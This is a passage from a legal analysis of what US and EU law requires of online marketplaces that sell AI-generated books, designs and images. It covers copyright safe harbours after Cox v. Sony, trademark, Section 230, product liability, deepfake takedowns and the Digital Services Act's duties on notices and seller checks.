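Justice Sotomayor warned that the decision "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", since companies have little reason to meet its conditions if they face no liability anyway. Goldstein (2026) agrees in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*. According to Mass Law Blog, Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer "do anything at all" under this rule.

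AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* replies that judges, not Congress, created contributory liability, so Congress could reasonably have added the safe harbour in case judges expanded that liability. This helps explain why Congress would protect companies from a liability that may not exist, but it doesn't show that those companies will keep removing infringing items.

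Ochoa thinks companies that store users' material will still want to follow notice-and-takedown procedures, because the safe harbour protects them from direct and vicarious liability. They can still face both, and neither requires intent.

The argument applies more strongly to marketplaces than to internet providers. The appeal court rejected vicarious liability in Cox's case because Cox would have earned the same fees if all its subscribers had stopped infringing. A marketplace collects commission on each infringing sale, so that reasoning would not protect Etsy or Amazon.

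The safe harbour can protect a marketplace from vicarious liability even though its condition about money closely resembles the test for that liability, because courts define control differently in each. According to Ochoa, most courts find enough control for ordinary vicarious liability if a company can terminate a user's access. To lose the safe harbour under this condition, the company must have "something more" than that. A marketplace that can close accounts but has little other influence could therefore owe nothing under the safe harbour, even if it would otherwise be vicariously liable.

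*Lee v. SBS*, which a California federal court decided on 9 July 2026, is an early test of what *Cox* means for marketplaces. Lee, who had no lawyer, complained that karaoke machines on eBay contained songs whose copyrights he was enforcing. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, eBay apparently removed the machines he reported, but he wanted it to keep them from being listed again.

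The court dismissed Lee's claims against eBay. He had alleged that eBay knowingly left infringing machines on sale, but not that it encouraged infringement or had no substantial lawful use. The court also rejected vicarious liability, holding that eBay's ability to remove listings did not prove that it had the legal right and practical ability to stop the sellers. In August, the court also dismissed his claims against Google and YouTube.

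The court did not discuss whether eBay's commission was a direct financial interest. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog, this part of the test is harder for eBay because of how it charges. A better-funded rights owner could focus on the commission and present more evidence of control. But if other courts accept that the power to remove listings is not control, marketplaces will need the safe harbour less.

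Lee would probably have lost before *Cox* too, since courts have routinely refused to order staydown. But eBay might have had to defend itself until summary judgment, an expensive stage at which a court reviews the evidence before trial. Under the new test, eBay won before reaching that stage. Owners may be less willing to sue if they expect to lose so early, even when the marketplace has responded badly to their notices.

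### Trademarks

The DMCA's safe harbour does not cover trademarks. Under the Supreme Court's test for contributory trademark infringement, set in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a company is liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Courts have adapted this test to online marketplaces, so a brand owner's notice can matter even without a statute like the DMCA.

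*Tiffany v. eBay* limits what a marketplace has to do about infringing listings. Tiffany argued that eBay knew about the many counterfeits of its jewellery on the site and should have done more to stop them. As Ciula explains, the dispute was about what kind of knowledge makes a marketplace liable and who has to police the listings. In 2010, the Second Circuit ruled for eBay, holding that general knowledge that sellers were offering counterfeits was not enough to make it liable. eBay needed to know about particular infringing listings.

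Many Tiffany items on eBay were genuine second-hand jewellery, so eBay could not just remove everything with the brand's name. Print on demand may be different. The owner of the clothing brand Brandy Melville told Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace, that the site had no legitimate Brandy Melville products. In 2020, a trial court treated every use of the brand there as presumptively infringing. Technology & Marketing Law Blog points out that this goes too far, because parodies and some other uses are lawful.

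The same court suggested that Redbubble could be wilfully blind if it employed too few people to check its listings while profiting from the infringing sales they missed. The Ninth Circuit rejected such a broad approach in 2023, holding that contributory trademark liability requires knowledge of specific infringers or infringements. Understaffing alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for liability.

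Redbubble had less success on direct infringement. In a separate case brought by Ohio State University, a trial court held that Redbubble was not the seller of the infringing goods. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, reversed in 2021 because Redbubble did more to create the goods on its site than eBay does. As with copyright, a marketplace takes on more risk if it helps to make the product.

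Lawyers disagree about whether *Cox* also narrows contributory liability for trademark infringement. The Supreme Court rejected a knowledge test for copyright that closely resembles its own *Inwood* test for trademarks, and Ochoa sees no good reason for general principles of shared responsibility to differ between the two. But the Court relied partly on the close historical relationship between copyright and patent law, while trademark law has separate origins and exists partly to prevent confusion among buyers. Ochoa expects courts to disagree until the Supreme Court takes another case. Until then, a marketplace takes a clearer risk by ignoring a detailed trademark notice than by ignoring a copyright notice.

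### The shirt and the imitation book

Suppose a seller generates a new picture of a film character and offers it on a shirt that Etsy lists and another firm prints. The seller may infringe copyright even if the studio never drew that picture, because the studio controls adaptations as well as copies. Etsy probably is not liable before it receives a notice, since it has no duty to look for the design and does not make the shirt. Once it receives a proper notice, it must remove the listing promptly to keep its safe harbour.

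If Etsy ignored the notice, it would lose the safe harbour, but the studio would still have to prove a ground for liability. Before *Cox*, the studio could have argued that Etsy was knowingly contributing to the infringement. Now it would need evidence that Etsy encouraged the infringement, or a court willing to hold Etsy vicariously liable because of its commission and its power over listings. If the shirt also bore the film's logo, the studio could use the *Inwood* test.

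A marketplace that generates the picture with its own tool has a weaker defence, because section 512(c) protects the storage of material at a user's direction and the marketplace has done more than store the picture. The user's prompt may still help its defence, but the courts in these cases did not decide how much.

An imitation book may copy the original's text, as Kendzior says her fake "biography" did. Copying that much text makes a strong case for infringement, and a notice with both titles and some matching passages should be enough to get the ebook removed. If Amazon also prints the book, Kendzior could cite the Zazzle ruling to seek damages for the paperbacks. A generated version that rewords each paragraph is harder to judge. It can still infringe if it keeps enough of the original's particular scenes, characters and structure, but someone would have to compare the books to find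 out, because the listing won't show it.

Many imitations copy only an author's subject or style. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas from protection, and the Supreme Court has held that copyright does not protect facts. A seller may therefore generate another biography of Kashmir Hill from public information. The seller may also generate a novel with a popular author's short sentences, small-town setting and enemies who fall in love, if it does not copy the author's particular expression of them. These limits apply regardless of how a book was produced or how long it took.

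Notice and takedown gives the imitated author no remedy in such a case. She cannot honestly state that the book infringes her copyright, and she may owe damages if she knowingly makes a false claim. Amazon can leave the book on sale and keep its commission even if she proves that readers bought the imitation instead of her novel. If the seller puts her name on the cover, however, she may have a claim for false endorsement under federal trademark law.

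## What does US law require when the harm is not infringement?

An author has no copyright claim against someone who copies her style but not her words. Neither does a person who eats a poisonous mushroom on a book's advice, or a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake. They must rely on other laws, mostly state laws on defamation, privacy, negligence and defective products. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks many of these claims against the marketplace, but not against the seller.

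### What Section 230 shields

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021), publishing in this sense includes "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to post, change or withdraw an item.

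Unlike the copyright safe harbour, Section 230 sets no conditions about notices, repeat offenders or commissions. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone posted fake advertisements for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeal court, held that AOL was not liable even after his complaints. It reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would remove whatever anyone objected to, because removing it is cheaper than investigating.

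A separate provision protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. Amazon can therefore delete or keep a bad biography with little legal risk. If the book falsely accuses its subject of fraud, Amazon can ignore her complaints, but it could lose the copyright safe harbour if it ignored a proper copyright notice.

A marketplace may still remove the book to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial court refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will respond by removing more user content. Cope works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online speech, but the incentive she describes is real, particularly for a small marketplace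 that earns a few dollars from the item in dispute.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. Courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception includes publicity rights, which come from state law. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property law, while the Third Circuit let a newsreader's publicity claim against Facebook proceed in 2021. A woman whose face appears on a machine-generated shirt may therefore be able to sue the marketplace in Pennsylvania but not in California.

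### When the marketplace's own AI writes the content

Section 230 protects a marketplace from liability only for information that someone else provides, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. If a seller writes a book with ChatGPT, Amazon can still argue that the text came from someone else, but that argument is harder to make when the marketplace's own tool wrote the text.

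Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes two Section 230 cases that a California federal judge decided on the same day in March 2026. Both concerned scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images from the scammers' instructions, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and they lost.

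The *Bouck* plaintiffs also lost in June, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. That law would not bar claims over a book or a shirt, but the case shows that a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the marketplace did something unlawful.

Lawyers disagree about how far the *Bouck* reasoning will extend. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court has explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 should cover such output, and cites a Supreme Court ruling that treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive carrier of users' posts. The comparison fits generative AI less well, because a generator produces new sentences instead of passing on ones that somebody wrote.

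In November 2025, Amazon introduced Kindle Translate, an AI tool that translates sellers' ebooks. If the tool mistranslated "poisonous" as "edible", the false statement would be Amazon's own under the *Bouck* approach. Amazon would have a better defence if the seller's original already contained the error, because the tool would only have repeated it in another language.

### Selling a defective item

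Section 230 also offers weaker protection when a claim is about the product itself, because a lamp can cause a house fire regardless of what its listing says. Three cases against Amazon show how courts have handled such claims.

| Case | Product | Who stored and shipped it | Could Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (Fourth Circuit, 2019) | Headlamp | Amazon | No, under Maryland law |
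| *Bolger v. Amazon* (California appeal court, 2020) | Laptop battery | Amazon | Yes |
| *Loomis v. Amazon* (California appeal court, 2021) | Hoverboard | The outside seller | Yes |

The courts in *Erie* and *Bolger* both held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claims did not treat it as a publisher. They disagreed about whether Amazon had sold the product. In *Erie*, the court held that it had not, because it never owned the headlamp. In *Bolger*, the exploding-battery case, the court relied instead on the fact that Amazon had stored the battery, taken the buyer's money and shipped the battery in its own packaging.

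The court in *Loomis* went further, because Amazon never touched the hoverboard. Amazon did take the payment, keep a fee and control communication between buyer and seller, and the court considered that enough. A concurring judge argued that Amazon would find ways to prevent such accidents once it had to pay for them, much as Hua and Spier's model predicts.

Other courts have sided with Amazon. The Sixth Circuit's *Fox, et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2019) held that Amazon was not the seller of a hoverboard under Tennessee law. But Amazon had emailed buyers about the hoverboards, and the court let a jury decide whether it had taken on a duty to warn them and then failed to warn them adequately. A marketplace that sends a vague message to buyers of a foraging guide might face the same argument.

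Not all courts accept that selling falls outside Section 230. A trial court used it to dismiss a federal environmental case that sought to hold eBay liable for illegal items on its site. Morton calls the dismissal precedent-setting in *Amazon Sues Consumer Product Safety Commission; Fights Recall Ruling*.

These cases matter for generated products mainly in print on demand. Suppose a seller generates a dinosaur pattern for children's pyjamas and the fabric catches fire too easily. The defect is in the fabric, so it doesn't matter that a machine drew the pattern. An injured family could sue the printing company as the manufacturer, and in California it could probably sue the marketplace too.

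### Is Amazon a distributor?

Under federal safety law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer, retailer or distributor to recall a dangerous product. In July 2024, it decided unanimously that Amazon was the distributor of more than 400,000 items that outside sellers had offered through Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships their stock. The items included faulty carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

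The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a distributor as a person to whom a product is delivered or sold "for purposes of distribution in commerce", according to Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024). Amazon did not deny that the products were hazardous. In March 2025 it sued the Consumer Product Safety Commission, arguing that it was only a logistics provider and that the commission could not order logistics providers to carry out recalls, CBS News reported.

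Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) describes settlement talks between Amazon and the CPSC as still under way in March 2026. On 24 November 2026, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's case. Amazon told Dow Jones that it was "reviewing our options", according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon has until late January 2027 to appeal.

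The ruling helps buyers in states that follow *Erie*, because Amazon can be a distributor under federal law without owning the product. But the dispute concerned goods in Amazon's warehouses, so the ruling does not establish that Etsy is a distributor of a shirt that a separate firm prints and ships, and it does not apply to ebooks.

### Is false advice a defective product?

A foraging guide with no physical defect can still kill a reader if its contents are wrong. A US court considered a very similar case in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher.

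The Ninth Circuit held that strict liability applies to a book's paper and binding but not to the ideas in it, because fear of lawsuits could stop people from publishing useful information. It also held that a publisher has no general duty to check whether a book is accurate. The readers compared the book to aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. The court replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use such a tool.

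Putnam chose to publish the encyclopedia, whereas Amazon does not choose KDP titles in that way, so a court that followed *Winter* would be unlikely to expect more checking from Amazon than from Putnam. Section 230 gives Amazon a second defence, at least for the ebook. That defence is less certain for the printed copy, because Section 230 covers information that people provide through the internet and a paperback arrives by post.

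*Winter* is a weaker defense for a marketplace that knows about a deadly error. Putnam had no warning, so the court did not have to decide what a publisher must do after a reader reports that a book shows the wrong mushroom. A reader poisoned by the paperback after such a report would have the best chance of winning, while a reader of the ebook would still have to overcome *Zeran*.

She could instead base her claim on how the marketplace recommends books. *Suddeth* weighs against this claim, and similar recent claims over social media have had mixed results. In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed claims that the design of several platforms had helped to radicalise the gunman in the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that Section 230 barred the claims against Amazon and three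 other defendants. The claims against the rest failed because the gunman's own decision broke the causal chain.

The judges limited the second ruling to cases where a platform's features harmed the killer and not the plaintiffs directly. The causal chain is shorter for a reader who is poisoned by following a book's instructions. But her complaint would still depend on the book's content, and Section 230 most clearly covers claims of that kind.

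### Self-publishing platforms and *Roe v. Amazon*

People embarrassed by a self-published book have not done much better. In December 2014, Greg McKenna published *A Gronking to Remember*, an erotic comedy about a married woman's obsession with a football player. For the cover, he took a couple's engagement photograph from the internet without asking. The cover appeared on national television, and the couple sued McKenna, Amazon, Barnes & Noble and the ebook distributor Smashwords.

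In *Roe v. Amazon.com et al* (2016), the couple argued that the companies were publishers because they formatted and printed books, shared the income with authors and could make McKenna change the cover. Judge Thomas Rose of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio disagreed. He called self-publishing the "next logical step after the photocopier" and reasoned that nobody would sue Xerox over what a customer copied. He therefore did not need to apply Section 230.

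Judge Rose had some reservations about the result. He observed that when publishing is free, people publish books that nobody would have thought worth publishing before, and that requiring a little checking could have a "social benefit". He wrote this more than six years before ChatGPT, and the point is stronger now that writing a book also costs almost nothing.

In *John Roe v. Amazon.com* (2017), the Sixth Circuit upheld the companies' victory but questioned the judge's First Amendment analysis. It found that the couple's image had no commercial value to the companies, and that the companies had no reason to know McKenna lacked permission. The couple argued that the companies should have asked, but the court said each had done so by requiring McKenna to promise that his book violated nobody's rights.

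Rothman (2017), in *Amazon Beats Right of Publicity Claim for Use of Photograph*, agrees that the companies should have won but criticises the requirement of commercial value, which leaves people who are not famous with little protection. The court's reliance on McKenna's promise is also a problem. McKenna was a real person whom the couple could sue, but a seller like "John Crane Miller" can easily make the same kind of promise, and it is worth nothing to the people he writes about.

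*Roe* is also a weak precedent. The appeals court did not publish its opinion as binding authority, and Proskauer's *No Liability for Self-Publishing Platforms over Author's Use of Unauthorized Cover Photo* (2017) points out that the court avoided the main questions of who counts as a publisher and whether Section 230 applies. McKenna changed the cover within about two days of hearing from the couple's lawyer, so no court had to decide what Amazon would owe if McKenna had ignored the complaint and Amazon had kept selling the book.

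Kashmir Hill would face all of these difficulties if she sued over the biography of her. The book invents a childhood diary and gets her coffee-maker wrong, but these errors hardly damage her reputation, so even a claim against the author would be doubtful. If the book had accused her of inventing stories, she would have a good defamation claim against the author, but nobody can find him. She would have to overcome Section 230 to hold Amazon liable.

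### Finding the seller

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to identify their "high-volume" sellers. A seller qualifies if they make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods, totaling $5,000 or more, within 12 months, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New Requirements for Online Marketplaces*. The marketplace has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details, and ten more to verify them, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*. Buyers must generally be able to see the seller's name and address once sales reach $20,000 a year.

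However, the Act covers only consumer products, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines in its guidance as "tangible personal property". That includes printed shirts and mugs, but apparently not ebooks, image files or 3D models. One generated ebook in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold more than 80,000 copies, but those sales would not make its seller high-volume under the Act.

Paperbacks are tangible. At $26.99, the price of Hill's biography, a seller would meet both thresholds by selling 200 copies across all their titles. But Amazon could argue that KDP authors are not third-party sellers, since Amazon prints the book, sells it and pays the author a royalty. Winning that argument would make it harder for Amazon to deny being the seller when a printed product injured someone.

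The Act also does not directly help bystanders. It does not require a marketplace to check what a seller sells or to pay for the harm, and a verified seller may have no money to compensate bystanders.

### Removing intimate images

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the subject of a sexual deepfake a right to removal that the subject of a false biography lacks. It became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. They must now remove an intimate image, whether a real photograph or a "digital forgery", within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. According to the FTC, which enforces this duty, they must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

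This is a partial staydown duty, and it works better for photographs than for generated images. A seller can generate a slightly different picture of the same woman in seconds, and because the new picture is not identical, she may have to send another request. The FTC suggests that platforms consider using digital fingerprints to block images they have already removed.

The Take It Down Act applies to public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user content, and to those that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent (FTC, 2026 warning letter). *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) notes that there is no minimum size, so the Act also covers sites with few users.

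Civitai, which hosts its users' images, fits the first description well. Etsy and Amazon's store are harder to classify. Outside sellers supply their listings, so the exclusion that Latham & Watkins describes, for sites whose operator preselects the content, does not clearly apply to them. But a court could decide that a shop primarily provides goods rather than a forum. According to the FTC (2026), Amazon was among 15 companies that received a letter reminding them of the Act, but Amazon also owns the video-streaming site Twitch, so the letter does not show whether the Act covers its bookshop.

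The law leaves a larger gap for deepfakes made to order. The buyer's request may contain only an ordinary photograph and a description of what he wants, and neither is an intimate image that the platform has to remove. The seller may then deliver the deepfake privately, so the woman it depicts never learns that there is anything to report. She can require its removal only once she finds it on a platform that the Act covers.

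Criminal law can apply to the seller sooner. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without her consent, if the publisher intends to harm her or does harm her. A court might have to decide whether sending the picture to one customer counts as publishing it. If the person depicted is a child, older laws make the sale a serious crime, and online services must report such images once they know about them, though they have no general duty to search for them.

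### Deception and labels

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It applies to someone who sells a book falsely attributed to Jane Friedman, and to a marketplace that itself deceives buyers. Section 230 does not protect a marketplace's own false statements. If a marketplace's AI shopping assistant told a customer that a foraging guide was reliable, the marketplace would probably have to defend that statement as its own.

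A marketplace that prohibits bad products is usually not promising buyers that it has none. The *Bouck* plaintiffs sued Meta for breaking its terms of service, which prohibit scams, but the judge read those terms as imposing duties on users. A court would probably read Etsy's disclosure rule the same way if a buyer sued Etsy over a print that the seller hadn't disclosed was AI-generated.

No federal statute appears to require sellers to label generated books, images or designs. The closest state law, California's AI Transparency Act, requires the makers of popular image, video and audio generators to embed hidden data identifying the output as AI-generated, starting on 2 August 2026 under a 2025 amendment. The law exempts text, so it does not help anyone identify a generated book. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large social networks, file-sharing sites, messaging services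 and search engines, but not ordinary marketplaces, to show users such data.

A narrower New York law, which took effect in June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose when an advertisement features a realistic AI-generated performer. A seller who shows a shirt on an AI-generated person may therefore have to label the listing picture, but not the generated design on the shirt.

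## What does EU law require of a marketplace for each product and seller?

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives marketplaces one safe harbour that covers both copyright infringement and false accusations. In the United States, a marketplace can lose its protection by ignoring a copyright complaint, but not by ignoring a complaint about a false accusation. The DSA has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. It protects a marketplace from liability for a seller's listing if the marketplace does not know that the listing is illegal, or if it removes the listing "expeditiously" once it knows. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowing.

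The text published by the Council of the European Union defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, including through the sale of a product. That covers infringing shirts, sexual deepfakes, sales pitches that mislead buyers, and defamation. If the generated biography of Kashmir Hill had accused her of fraud, Amazon would risk its safe harbour in the EU by ignoring a clear complaint from her. The rules on illegal content do not apply to a dull book full of harmless mistakes, because such a book is lawful.

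As in the United States, a marketplace that loses the safe harbour is liable only if it broke another law, often a national one. Even if it keeps the safe harbour, a court may still order it to end or prevent an infringement.

### When a marketplace is more than a host

The leading case is *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided under an older directive with almost the same hosting rule. The Court held that a marketplace loses the safe harbour if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them, as it does when it promotes offers or helps sellers optimise their presentation. Storing offers, setting terms of service and charging for the service are not enough, so a marketplace does not lose the safe harbour merely by taking a commission.

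Advertising is riskier. eBay had bought search advertisements that appeared when people searched for L'Oréal's brands and linked to offers on its site. Etsy also advertises its sellers' goods on search engines. If it advertised an infringing shirt this way, a film studio could argue that Etsy had played an active role in that sale.

Etsy might reply that software chose which listing to advertise. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court held that a platform does not learn of specific illegal uploads just because it automatically indexes and recommends content. But YouTube recommended videos on its own site, whereas Etsy pays another company to advertise a particular shirt and earns more if it sells.

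Under Article 6(3) of the DSA, a marketplace cannot use the safe harbour against a consumer-law claim if it presents an offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, is supplying the product. Amazon prints and sells the paperbacks that authors publish through KDP, so a buyer could easily believe that she is dealing with Amazon. She could then rely on Article 6(3) if the book misled her about its contents, but an author whose work the book imitates could not, because the author's claim does not come from consumer law.

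A brand owner may be able to hold a marketplace directly liable by showing that the marketplace itself used the trademark. In *Coty v Amazon* (2020), the Court held that Amazon did not use a perfume's trademark merely by storing bottles for a seller without knowing that they infringed. But Jeon and colleagues summarise the 2022 Louboutin ruling as holding that a marketplace can be directly liable in some circumstances, such as when it displays infringing sellers' advertisements and also stocks and delivers their goods.

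The test in *Louboutin v Amazon* depends on what a reasonably observant shopper would think. Amazon showed its own offers and outside sellers' offers in the same format, under its own logo, which could give shoppers the impression that it was selling the shoes itself. The Court left the national courts to decide whether shoppers would get that impression. Etsy names the shop beside each item and does not ship the goods, so it is less likely to be liable under this test than a marketplace that prints a branded shirt and ships it in its own packaging.

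### Searching for illegal items

Article 8 bans any general obligation on marketplaces to monitor what they store or look for signs of illegal activity, so an EU country cannot require Etsy to check every new design for copied characters.

Etsy may still choose to search for illegal items. Under Article 7, a marketplace that searches diligently and in good faith does not lose the safe harbour solely for searching. This partly answers Lefouili and Madio's complaint that EU rules discourage platforms from looking. But once a marketplace finds an infringing shirt, it knows about the shirt and has to remove it, so a marketplace that earns a lot from such shirts may still prefer not to search.

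Courts can order narrower searches. *L'Oréal v eBay* allows a court to make a marketplace prevent further infringements of the same trademark by the same seller. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court allowed orders to remove a defamatory post, identical copies, and versions with essentially the same message, provided that the platform did not have to assess each one itself. Software can find identical copies of a shirt design, but a newly generated picture of the same character is harder to cover with such an order because somebody has to judge whether it infringes.

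The EU's 2019 copyright directive sets a stricter rule for sites such as YouTube, which must make best efforts to keep reported works from reappearing. Online marketplaces are exempt from this rule.

Data protection law can require a marketplace to check content before publishing it. In *X v Russmedia* (2025), someone used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. If the advertiser is not the person described, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. The safe harbour does not excuse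 a marketplace from these duties.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring, because a marketplace can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without checking the others too. For sexual deepfakes, however, it adds a check before publication, which notice and takedown does not provide. A site like Civitai would probably have to ask for proof of a named woman's consent before publishing a request for sexual pictures of her.

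### Notices, removals and appeals

Anyone can report an illegal item under Article 16. A reader who recognises a stolen chapter can send a notice herself, whereas a US copyright notice must come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. She has to explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location and her name and email address, and state that she believes the notice is accurate. People who report sexual images of children need not identify themselves.

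The marketplace must decide on a notice in a timely and diligent way, though the law sets no fixed deadline, and tell the sender the result. A notice counts as knowledge under the safe harbour only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Kendzior could meet this test by sending matching passages from her own book and the fake biography, but an author whose imitator has reworded every paragraph might not be able to. The notice system therefore works best against crude copies, and text generators make it easy to produce copies that are harder to recognise.

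Article 17 requires a marketplace to give the seller specific reasons when it removes a book, makes it harder to find, withholds payment or closes an account. The marketplace must cite the law or contract term involved, mention any use of automated tools, and explain how the seller can challenge the decision. It doesn't have to do this for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which probably includes some fake books published in bulk. An author in the EU whom Amazon wrongly accused of infringement would have a legal right to an explanation, which the author in the Publishers Weekly story never received.

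She would then have at least six months to complain to the marketplace, free of charge. Under Article 20, the marketplace cannot leave the decision on her complaint entirely to software. If it rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body, which normally decides within 90 days. She pays little or nothing, and the marketplace pays the body's fees if she wins. The body's decision isn't binding, and she can still go to court. The person who reported an item has the same rights of appeal, so an imitated author whose notice the marketplace refused can also use them.

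Marketplaces must give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers*, which are expert organisations that national regulators have approved. An authors' association could apply for this status. If approved, it would have to publish yearly figures on its notices, and it could lose the status if many of them were inaccurate.

Article 23 requires a marketplace to suspend sellers who frequently offer "manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. The marketplace must consider the number and share of illegal items, their seriousness and, where possible, the seller's intent. The rule does not apply to someone who has published hundreds of poor but lawful books. The marketplace must also stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. This would eventually stop an imitator who keeps reporting original books as copies, but it would not protect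 the first author he reports.

### Checks on sellers

Under Article 30, a marketplace must identify each trader before letting them offer goods to consumers in the EU. It must collect:

- their name, address, phone number and email address;
- a copy of their identity document, or an electronic equivalent;
- their payment account details;
- their entry in a trade register, if they have one;
- their promise to offer only products that comply with EU law.

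The marketplace must make best efforts to check that each trader's information is reliable and complete, and it must suspend a trader who fails to correct false details. The product page must show the trader's contact details, its register entry and its promise to offer only products that comply with EU law.

The EU rule goes much further than the INFORM Consumers Act, which applies only after 200 sales of tangible goods. The EU rule applies before the first sale and does not exclude ebooks, image files or 3D models. It does exclude private sellers, who can be hard to distinguish from traders. In *Kamenova* (2018), the Court held that having eight listings on a website did not by itself make a woman a trader. Someone who publishes generated books every week to earn money would have trouble arguing that they are a private seller.

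These rules should make it harder for "John Crane Miller" to disappear. However, Article 30 applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, and Amazon could argue that a KDP buyer contracts with Amazon. If Amazon is right, it doesn't have to publish the author's details, but it also looks more like a seller than a host. Publishing those details would also take away the privacy of an honest novelist who writes under a pen name.

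An injured bystander may still need a court or regulator to get information that is not public. The marketplace can disclose this information only where the law requires it to, and must delete it six months after its contract with the trader ends.

Under Article 31, a marketplace must design its site so that traders can provide the identification, labelling and safety information that EU law requires, and must make best efforts to check that they have done so before their products go on sale. Afterwards, it must make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods. These checks can catch a product that a regulator has already listed, such as a faulty phone charger, but will rarely catch a generated design, because each one can be new.

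Once a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product, Article 32 requires it to tell everyone who bought the product in the previous six months that the product is illegal, who sold it and how they can seek redress. If the marketplace lacks some buyers' contact details, it must publish the information on its site. This gives it a reason to act early, since the longer an illegal product stays on sale, the more customers it has to notify.

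Many of these duties do not apply to platforms run by small companies, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | Article | Does a small marketplace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and decide notices | 16 | Yes |
| Give sellers reasons for restrictions | 17 | Yes |
| Report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 18 | Yes |
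| Handle complaints and join dispute settlement | 20–21 | No |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers | 22 | No |
| Suspend repeat offenders | 23 | No |
| Identify traders | 30 | No |
| Design for compliance and check at random | 31 | No |
| Tell buyers about illegal products | 32 | No |

A platform that outgrows the exemption usually has another 12 months before the exempted duties apply. Very large online platforms are never exempt and must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The exemption saves a new craft marketplace a lot of paperwork, but it also covers a small site that specialises in custom deepfakes. That site must answer notices, but the DSA does not require it to know who its sellers are.

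### Dangerous products and dangerous content

Since 13 December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required a marketplace to act on a regulator's order about a dangerous product within two working days and to process other safety notices within three. The regulator can also order the marketplace to remove identical offers, if reliable software can find them without the marketplace making its own assessment. Each product listing must show the manufacturer's contact details, any necessary safety warnings and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a responsible person inside it.

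These rules suit the flammable dinosaur pyjamas, but they are a poor fit for a book with false information. A printed book is a consumer product, and following a foraging guide's advice is a normal use of it. However, the features that the Regulation lists for judging safety, such as composition, labelling and warnings, relate more to objects than to the accuracy of a text. A regulator could try to treat the guide as dangerous, but its case would be uncertain.

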